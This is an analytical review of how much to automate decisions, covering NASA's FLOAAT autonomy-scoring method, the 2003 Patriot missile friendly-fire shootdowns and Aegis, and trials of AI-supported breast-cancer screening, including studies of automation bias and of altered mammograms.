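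The listed scores don't support Proud and colleagues' claim that "decide" functions tend to be the least autonomous in each phase. The "decide" functions average about 4.9 before launch and about 5.7 during ascent, while every "observe" function in those phases scores 4.0. The team did warn that a 5 from the questionnaire might not yet correspond to a 5 on the scale. Until they calibrated the formulas, the scores were mainly useful for identifying which functions leaned towards more autonomy than others, so two decimal places were far too precise.

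### Testing two recommendations

By version 4.0, FLOAAT had separate scales for autonomy and automation. Autonomy now meant how much the vehicle and its crew could do without ground control, and automation meant how much computers could do without people. In 2005 NASA tried the method on rendezvous and docking for its next planned spacecraft, the Crew Exploration Vehicle. The study produced 21 requirements, each specifying who had the authority to decide.

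For a master's thesis at Texas A&M University, *Methodology for Prototyping Increased Levels of Automation for Spacecraft Rendezvous Functions*, Hart (2007) then built software for two of the decisions to see whether the recommended levels were right. Hart had helped create FLOAAT, so this was not an independent test. Flight controllers were making both decisions at level 2, using the computer as an aid. For both, FLOAAT recommended level 4, where the controllers and the computer each rank the options and the computer's ranking takes precedence.

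Hart used fuzzy logic, which applies if-then rules to approximate terms such as "precise" and "degraded". Neural networks seemed a poor choice, partly because they follow explicit rules badly. An earlier network for deciding when a Mars lander should abort had also failed to detect that an abort was needed in cases unlike its training data.

The first prototype calculated how long a spacecraft can delay an engine burn on its way to the space station. A delay changes the path and uses more propellant. Controllers found the limit by running a trajectory program repeatedly, which took at least a few minutes, and then chose between two ways of doing the late burn. The prototype took about five seconds. When Hart varied the starting position and speed, the prototype found maximum delays of 88 to 128 seconds for one method and 46 to 70 for the other, and it always recommended the method that allowed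 the longer delay. This matched level 4. Hart thought a higher level was probably feasible, but that users would first need time to build trust.

The second prototype assessed whether the spacecraft would be in an acceptable position for the burn that sends it towards the station. It rated the severity of any position error from 0 to 10, using two boundaries and the accuracy of the navigation, which a person still had to estimate. A person also had to decide what the rating meant when the crew might be busy with another fault. Only part of the decision reached level 4, and Hart classed the whole as level 2. The model was also stricter than the controllers, who in practice accepted some positions outside its boundaries.

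Hart concluded that the recommended levels were accurate, but one match and one partial failure are weak support for that conclusion. Hart also chose functions that experts already wanted to automate and that available techniques were likely to handle. The successful prototype shows only that software can work at level 4. To show that level 4 is the right choice, Hart would have needed to compare it with levels 3 and 5 while controllers used each one.

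The partial failure is more informative. The 2003 questionnaire included a question about whether a function was more art than science, yet two years later FLOAAT recommended level 4 for a decision that depended on subjective judgments. Perhaps the answer to that question carried too little weight, or perhaps the experts didn't notice how much judgment was involved until someone tried to write the rules. Hart recommended that future versions treat subjective inputs and outputs as a possible limit on automation. A single score for a broad requirement can also hide the fact that its parts need different levels. FLOAAT had scored the whole requirement to decide whether to keep or change the trajectory plan, but the prototype covered only one part of it.

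### The case for and against scores

The questionnaire is useful mainly because it makes people give their reasons. An engineer who thinks level 6 is too high for a function can look up the answers behind it and dispute, for example, the claim that a person could recognise a bad output. Taking the lower limit is also sensible, because it stops a large saving from compensating for a lack of trust. Within each half of the questionnaire, though, a good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another.

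The scores are still expert opinion. Proud and colleagues acknowledged that personal bias and technical background could affect them, and proposed averaging scores from several people with the right mix of backgrounds. Averaging reduces random error, but it can also hide disagreement. If one expert scores a function 2 and another scores it 8, the average is 5, and the disagreement is probably more useful to a designer than the average.

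Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic objection. They doubt that levels of automation can predict how crews perform in complex work. They think the behaviour of a complex system emerges from the whole, so researchers should base design principles on observation instead of deducing performance from a model. If they are right, better weights won't fix the tool. Hart's second prototype gives them some support, since building it revealed a problem that the score had not.

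The trust limit is the weakest part of the method because it combines whether the function deserves trust, which depends on matters such as testing and foreseeable situations, with whether people will feel that trust. The questionnaire's notes mention a tool that rated landing sites by comparing a single number with 1. Users found it foreign and never trusted it, and the notes don't mention its accuracy. Trusting a function that doesn't deserve it is more dangerous. If a team raises the trust limit by educating users without improving the function, the method will recommend more automation for a function that is no more reliable, which invites over-reliance.

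The trust limit is also a forecast, because operators' real trust develops later, as they see the system succeed and fail. A deliberate attack could change that trust in a day. The team wanted operators to contribute to the scoring, but according to a note beside the question about familiarity, the designer should fill in the form. The team expected to repeat the scoring during design, prototyping and testing, but the paper doesn't provide for repeating it once the vehicle is flying.

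Another project at Johnson Space Center left more of the choice to the people using the system. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues (2008) describe software that lets people choose whether each step of a crew procedure runs manually or automatically, so that autonomy increases gradually. Users can then base the level of automation on experience instead of a forecast. However, after a run of easy successes, a crew might automate a step that it should still check.

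### The scale without the questionnaire

At least one recent project has adopted the scale without the scoring. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, uses it to design teams of people and uncrewed naval vessels. The paper gives each of the eight levels a name, such as "task delegation" for level 4 and "goal delegation" for level 6, and states for each level whether the human is in, on or out of the loop.

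Van Tuijn and colleagues built one interface for level 4 and one for level 6, and two naval experts tried both in a scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither level was clearly better throughout. The team then combined the two levels in one system, which works mostly at level 6 when it gathers and interprets information, ranks possible actions at level 4, and carries out routine manoeuvres by itself. Two more experts assessed this version and also preferred different levels for different steps. This agrees with the NASA team's starting point, but four experts are a very small sample. Van Tuijn and colleagues also say that they have not yet fully evaluated the claims for the combined design.

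*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025) goes back to describing a whole vehicle at once, with six levels modelled on those used in the car and aircraft industries. That may help with public acceptance, but an engineer can't use it to decide who should start a pad abort. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, a paper on autonomous ships, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) argue that autonomy is either present or absent and that a scale misrepresents it. The NASA team took the opposite view, which is more useful for deciding who does what, because a ship that steers itself may still need a person to decide whether to turn back.

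Assigning a level to each function can still mislead if the level's label is wrong. Van Tuijn and colleagues describe level 4 as keeping the human in the loop, but at that level the system carries out its own proposal if the person doesn't choose in time. Their combined design works the same way for safety-critical and escalatory actions. They call this "human-approved execution", but the system may act either after explicit approval or when a visible countdown ends, so an action can count as approved when the operator has done nothing.

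## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: operators who could only veto

Patriot is the US Army's main air defence missile system. A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station, where a small crew watches symbols for the objects the radar is tracking. Software uses fixed rules, not learned ones, to decide whether each object is an aircraft or a missile and whether it is hostile. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American fighter fired on a Patriot battery.

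Once the software has classified a track as hostile, a battery in semi-automatic mode holds fire until an operator authorises the shot (level 5 on Sheridan's ten-level scale). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (level 6).

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He writes that the contractor adapted Safeguard's firing logic for Patriot, which works much lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. Early studies found the logic "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations, so in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

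In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for semi-automatic mode. The Army was very pleased with the results. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about over-reliance on automated air defence, but he could not persuade the Army to be more careful. By 2002 the Army's official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

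### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the shooting down of a Tornado by a Patriot battery. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Such missiles home in on radar signals, so the symbol meant that their battery was the target. The battery sent an electronic "friend or foe" challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and the missile killed both airmen.

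Several separate faults had produced that picture:

- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Its crew had checked the switches and did not know.
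- The battery could send the encrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

To hold fire, the crew had to decide that the threat was false while everything on their screen indicated that it was real. They did not need to identify the object. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting meant risking their lives on the system being wrong, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)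 reported that US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

This crew may not have been limited to a veto. The British summary states that the crew "launched the missile" but does not name the engagement mode. It calls the battery "autonomous", but this refers to its missing data link. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both shootdowns. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. If the Tornado shootdown was one of these, the battery's crew were in the loop, and requiring their approval protected the aircraft no better than allowing them only a veto would have.

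Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause this loss. The British findings suggest otherwise, since the board concluded that an encrypted reply from the Tornado would have prevented both the wrong classification and the shot.

### The F-16

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. A radar lock can be a pilot's last warning before a missile launch. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile (Ding, 2024, *Machine Failing*), but nobody was hurt.

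The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Its public summary has one sentence on this incident and does not cover how the software had classified the F-16, what the battery's crew saw or how long they had. The F-16's pilot decided to shoot, and the crew could not have prevented it by using their veto in the control station.

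The pilot had reason to be nervous. Ding writes that pilots feared flying in airspace that Patriots were tracking because Patriot radars so often locked on to their aircraft. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy F/A-18 pilot, described avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home.

### The F/A-18

A Patriot missile killed White near Karbala on 2 April. By then the procedure had changed. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any shot, so batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby. No launcher could fire until someone returned it to "ready".

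There are two accounts of what happened next. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the one that Central Command released. In this version, a battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, also mistook the aircraft for a missile and concluded that it was under attack. Each report made the others more convincing, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

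In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference between radars had produced a false track on the screens. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. When the first launcher became ready, it fired. Near the target, the interceptor switched on its seeker to look for a ballistic missile and detected White's aircraft instead.

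The accounts disagree about whether the radars were tracking the aircraft and whether anyone meant to fire. Ding supports Hawley on the radars, describing how Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could generate "ghost tracks" resembling ballistic missiles. If that happened here, neither battery independently confirmed the other's findings, because their radars had produced the error together. It would also explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile, which Central Command's summary left unexplained.

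If Hawley is right, the officer had to remember which mode his batteries were in to prevent the shot. He could still have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board thought he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand, but Hawley considers the board's judgment hindsight. Central Command later announced that nobody would face disciplinary action.

The standby rule was supposed to add a human decision before each shot. But the command that enabled firing was also the one a person would naturally give to get ready, so they could authorise a shot without knowing it.

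### Why the operators gave so little protection

Hawley joined the Army's investigation in 2004, after Major General Michael Vane asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of supervision and that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably.

The crews also had almost no evidence from outside the system they were supposed to check. The National Research Council's panel on air traffic control had wanted automation to compare sensors with one another, but a Patriot battery in 2003 had little to compare its radar with. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Navy ships were a long way from sharing their data routinely, and that a battery could be "very much alone". The one outside check was the friend-or-foe challenge. The encrypted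 version performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, so a missing reply was weak evidence of an enemy. The software and the crews still treated it as an important sign.

The British board described the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but their training had covered generic threats and neglected false alarms. According to Hawley, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience after 1991. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), he reports that the Army's own inquiry criticised the emphasis on rote drills over critical thinking. Testers had found before the shootdown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but according to Ding, nobody corrected the fault or told operators about it in training.

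Finally, the Army presented the system as reliable, and in one sense it was. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same month, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Suppose there were two million observations, and the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million. That would add two false alarms to the nine real ones, so 2 of 11 alarms would be wrong even though the system was right about friendly aircraft 99.9999% of the time.

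In the war itself, two of the 11 shots were wrong. The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles, because US batteries fired at only one supposed anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado. A crew who knew how rare real threats were, and how many friendly aircraft were overhead, would have had good reason to doubt the symbol, but their training had led them to expect the opposite.

Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, because they had so little time and information to override the system. He is too sceptical about the Tornado, since the Patriot crew only had to wait, and someone who had practised on false alarms and knew what weapons Iraq had might have done so. His argument is more convincing for the F/A-18, at least if the fault itself caused the batteries to agree.

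### How commanders changed the level

The Army and the Air Force responded to the losses by changing what had to happen before a Patriot could fire.

| Period | What a shot required | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Tornado loss | In automatic mode, no operator stopping it | About a minute to find a reason to stop it |
| Between the two shootdowns | A launcher at "ready" | Getting ready could itself start the shot |
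| After the F/A-18 loss | Specific authorisation from the Air Force, even in self-defence | Often too slow for ballistic missiles |
| Later, with "Weapon Safe" switched on | Explicit consent from the operators to each engagement | Needs skilled operators and enough time |

Hawley judged that the Air Force's restriction effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries did not fire again during the invasion, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. He reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. After the war, engineers added a control called Weapon Safe, which does what the standby rule was supposed to do without the risk that preparing a launcher will cause it to fire.

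The Army also changed its training. Crews now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question the system's classifications. But the courses did not get much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Hawley writes that similar errors kept happening in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

The investigators blamed the 2003 errors on equipment faults, broad criteria, poor communications and training, and did not attribute any of the shootdowns to Iraqi jamming or deception. These failures damaged trust in the system as an adversary's attack might have. Two conspicuous mistakes led the Air Force to withdraw permission to fire from a system that had stopped every ballistic missile it engaged. If Iraq had still had missiles to launch, the restriction could have led to more deaths than the errors that prompted it.

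### The Navy's Aegis

The US Navy has a comparable ship-based system called Aegis. Kahn and colleagues compare the two to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias. Both systems can identify tracks automatically or leave this to people, and both can either wait for an operator to fire or fire unless an operator intervenes. The Army preferred automatic engagement and taught crews to trust it, while the Navy preferred human decisions. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and warned them in a 1991 training manual that the friend-or-foe equipment might be malfunctioning.

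The Navy's approach had failed too. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking fighter might. Kahn and colleagues see this as the reverse of the Patriot errors, because the crew failed to trust a system that was right. They attribute the difference between the services to doctrine and training.

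The documents support them on why the Army ran Patriot as it did, but their argument about how much the Navy's doctrine would have helped is less persuasive. The comparison covers a few disasters in different wars, with no count of how many aircraft each system tracked safely. The same Navy manual also told crews who were short of time and had received no correct friend-or-foe response to assume that the contact was an enemy, much as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

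Ding's rival explanation starts years earlier, with how contractors developed both systems. They fixed the requirements first and let operators evaluate the result only near the end, when it was too late to change much. One Aegis engineer with combat experience had argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy's ships did not have one, so sailors had to work out the change in altitude, in their heads or on paper, from readings taken at different times.

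Ding also cites a reconstruction by a Navy captain, Kristen Ann Dotterway, in which Aegis assigned the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for an American aircraft landing on a carrier. When the Vincennes crew looked up the old number, they would have received data for an aircraft that was descending. This is unproven, but if it is right, the crew believed the system's data and the Vincennes is not an example of distrust.

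Ding's theory explains why operators of both systems had poor tools for checking the machine, but not why the services used the systems so differently, because both came out of the same kind of development.

A more recent loss also counts against relying on doctrine, because the Navy's preference for human decisions did not stop one of its crews from making the kind of error that the Patriot crews had made. In December 2024, a month after Kahn and colleagues published their study, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the loss and a related near miss to many problems, some of them systemic. Kahn and colleagues had acknowledged that accidents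 remain possible under either approach.

### Is missile defence too fast for human approval?

The case for automatic fire is strongest against a large salvo of ballistic missiles. If twenty arrive within a few minutes, operators who must approve each interception will probably not approve them all in time, and every missile they miss may kill people. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that such attacks require a high degree of automation. He warns that operators who distrust the system and supervise it too closely can also cause a defence to fail.

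Patriot did not face a heavy missile attack in 2003. It engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, and the Defense Science Board concluded that a largely automatic protocol designed for heavy attacks suited those conditions poorly. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control. A battery could fire automatically during a salvo and require an operator's consent the rest of the time, or it could fire automatically only at tracks that are unmistakably ballistic missiles.

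This does not settle the question for anti-radiation missiles, where a battery may have only a minute even on a quiet day and the crew die if they wrongly hold fire. Nor would it necessarily have saved White, whose aircraft the system had classified as a ballistic missile. But the argument from speed also undermines the usual reassurance that a person can veto an automatic system. If the crew have no time to approve a shot, they hardly have time to recognise a bad one and veto it. People then have to prevent bad shots beforehand, for example by narrowing the criteria, repairing the transponders and giving returning aircraft safe corridors.

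### From fixed levels to human judgment

In a separate 2012 report on autonomy, the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to stop basing designs on levels of autonomy. It argued that levels focus designers on the computer when they should be thinking about how the computer and its operators work together. It also shared the civilian critics' objection that a level fixes a division of labour that may need to change during a mission. The board wanted designers to decide explicitly which decisions to delegate, to whom and in which phase of a mission, and what they would give up by doing so.

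Patriot illustrates the complaint. Its engagement modes fit neatly into levels 5 and 6, but those labels did not show whether the crew had a working data link or whether "ready" meant "fire". Hawley thinks that publications such as the 2012 report, though generally very good, understate how hard it is to get people to supervise these systems well.

In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. Both the original and the January 2023 revision require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". "Levels" does not refer to a numbered scale, and the directive does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some weapons that operators supervise are exempt from this review,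 including those that defend bases and ships with people in them against sudden or massed attacks, so existing missile defences can keep their automatic modes.

An older, stricter law, which Hawley quotes, forbids command systems for certain defences against strategic missiles from opening fire "except by affirmative human decision". The directive's more flexible wording suits a job where the right amount of human control differs between a quiet night and a salvo. However, "appropriate" could mean very little in practice. Hawley writes that air defence units had worked for about twenty years under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined, and that officials considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

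ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, proposes addressing this earlier, by certifying systems before the government awards a contract. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in the field. Weapon Safe is a partial counterexample, since engineers added it to a system that had been in service for about twenty years. But they added it only after three deaths, and it still relies on an operator who can tell when to withhold consent.

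## Breast-cancer screening: one human reader or two

Breast-cancer screening has long included an independent second opinion, which the Patriot crews lacked. Two radiologists separately examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts) for signs of cancer. In Germany, if either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. European guidelines recommend this double reading because a single reader misses more cancers. Even with two readers, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026).

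Double reading also takes a lot of work to find few cancers. Swedish radiologists find cancer in about five of every thousand women they screen, so nearly all second readings are of healthy women. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, and a programme could save much of their time if an AI system could tell which images need only one reader.

### Letting a risk score choose the number of readers

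The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested this idea in Sweden's national programme (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by the AI system Transpara. Sixteen radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

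Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. The score determined how many people looked at it:

| Risk score | Radiologists | What the radiologist received |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | The score |
| 8–9 | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10, riskiest 1% | Two | The same, with an instruction to recall unless the finding was obviously false |

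Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only after their own reading. They could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. The software produced no score for 368 examinations, which went to standard double reading.

On Sheridan's scale, this arrangement combines two levels. The AI assigned one or two readers to each case without anyone's approval, which is about level 7. The decision to recall a woman stayed at about level 4, since a radiologist made it even for the riskiest 1%. The amount of human checking changed from case to case, as in adaptive automation, but the AI's own risk estimate determined how closely people checked it.

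This creates a weakness, because if the AI gives a cancer a low score, the image loses its second reader and the remaining reader sees a score indicating a low risk of cancer. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed the score first to create a "beneficial bias" that would make radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and overlook fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Whether the bias is beneficial depends on how many cancers get low scores, so the trial also had to count the cancers that screening missed.

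### Cancers found and cancers missed

Those missed cancers show up as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the numbers behind them.

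| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

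The AI group had 29% more cancers found at screening, almost the same number of false positives and 44% fewer readings. (The trial counted readings, not hours, so the saving in time could be larger or smaller.)

The team had decided in advance that AI-supported reading would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the method passed narrowly. Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 11 fewer interval cancers, but chance could easily produce that difference. The trial shows that dropping most second readings did not make interval cancers much more common, but it doesn't show that the AI made them rarer.

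The 76 extra cancers found at screening were matched by only 11 fewer afterwards. Most of the other 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have caught in the next round, in which case the women gain if earlier treatment helps. Some may be cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). The evidence on cancer type is fairly reassuring. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to grow into the surrounding tissue, and the increase was mainly in small cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were still confined to where they started, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade ones. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, points out that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

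The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 1% of women the AI rated riskiest, about 255 of 655, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously false. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that a radiologist should have the final decision. The low recall rate alone can't establish that, because some of the women the radiologists didn't recall may have had cancer. But false positives were level and interval cancers were no worse, so the radiologists can't have been badly wrong overall.

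Radiologists' trust in the AI may have grown during the trial. Among the first 80,033 women, the detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Over the whole trial it was 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without, which implies rates of roughly 7 and 4.5 among the last 26,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the AI and perhaps trusted it more after seeing recalled women turn out to have cancer. However, the rate without AI fell, which growing trust does not explain, so part of the widening gap is probably due to chance.

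The trial used one AI product and images from one manufacturer's machines, in a programme that recalls few women. All but two of the radiologists had more than five years' experience. A programme with junior readers could get a different result.

### A safety net in Germany

Whereas MASAI removed one reader from most images, a larger German study called PRAIM kept both readers and added AI output to what they saw. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, whose images were read by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software came from Vara, a company that also employed some of the authors. It tagged 56.7% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it showed nothing unless a radiologist judged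 the images clear. It then displayed an alert with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert.

This "safety net" resembles the remedy Holmberg and colleagues proposed for disengaged users, because radiologists commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's. The radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. When the study appeared, the researchers did not yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts pointed to a real cancer, and they planned to find out from two to three years of follow-up.

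PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the normal-tagged images in the AI viewer and the rest in their usual software, partly because the AI viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together. This put more of the cancers into the comparison group, and the researchers had to change their planned analysis. After they adjusted for who had read the images and what the AI had predicted, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, at a similar recall rate. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment favours AI, as expected, but more than half of the apparent benefit depends on it. Most of the extra cancers were non-invasive, unlike in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM.

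The "normal" tag matters most when deciding whether to remove readers. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a normal-tagged examination and 30 seconds on one with no label. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group (0.13 per 1,000), compared with 25 among 107,164 in the comparison group (0.23 per 1,000). The tag may have made them less watchful, but this is only weak evidence because the numbers are small and the radiologists chose their own viewer. Experiments have since tested this possibility more directly.

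### When the AI is wrong

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying what a mammogram shows. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

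| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

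The problem is probably smaller in practice than these figures suggest. Sánchez notes that the study used no real AI system, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a system in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Choosing the exact category on a scale is also harder than deciding whether to recall someone. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms without help.

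A newer study does include readings without AI. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts while a device tracked their eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time. This is the error that matters most for MASAI's design, because a cancer the AI misses gets a low score and usually only one reader. But the study is small, and the researchers deliberately included an unusually high number of AI errors.

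How well experience protects a reader from automation bias seems to depend on the task. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when the AI raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers gave that rating equally often with and without the false alarm. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), the AI's output sometimes changed trainee radiologists' confidence but not their rating. The main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

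None of this contradicts MASAI. Its results already include any harm from radiologists following wrong scores, and overall they were still no worse than with two human readers. But those results reflect the AI's error rate in the trial. If the AI gets worse, a reader who relies on it is likely to get worse too. The earlier 1,000-decision example leaves this out because it assumes a fixed catch rate.

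Ordinary updates can change an AI model's error rate. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of one product on Norwegian mammograms. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave the top score to 87.1% and the newer one to 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The update was an improvement, but a score threshold that sends the right images to two readers with one version may not do so with the next.

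In comments to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested protecting readers by showing them how probable each AI output is, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The 2023 experiment did not test any of these measures.

### Altered mammograms

An attacker could raise the AI's error rate by altering mammograms. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) showed altered mammograms to an AI system and to five radiologists. The AI had classified 363 of the original images correctly, but it misclassified 69.1% of them after they were altered. Alterations meant to hide a cancer succeeded more often (42 of 44 images) than those meant to add a false one (209 of 319).

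The radiologists only had to say whether each image was real, without making a diagnosis, and they identified between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. Length of experience made no clear difference. After they studied altered images beside the originals, two readers got better at spotting alterations, one got worse, and two stayed about the same. One of the two who improved went from 51% to 65% on altered images but fell from 65% to 49% on real ones, so she had mostly become more likely to call any image altered.

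Half of the images in this experiment were altered, but almost none would be in a real programme, so false alarms would far outnumber true ones. Before the training, the best reader identified 71% of altered images and wrongly doubted 6% of real ones. At those rates, if an attacker altered ten images in a programme of 100,000 (an invented figure), the reader would catch about seven of them and raise about 6,000 false alarms.

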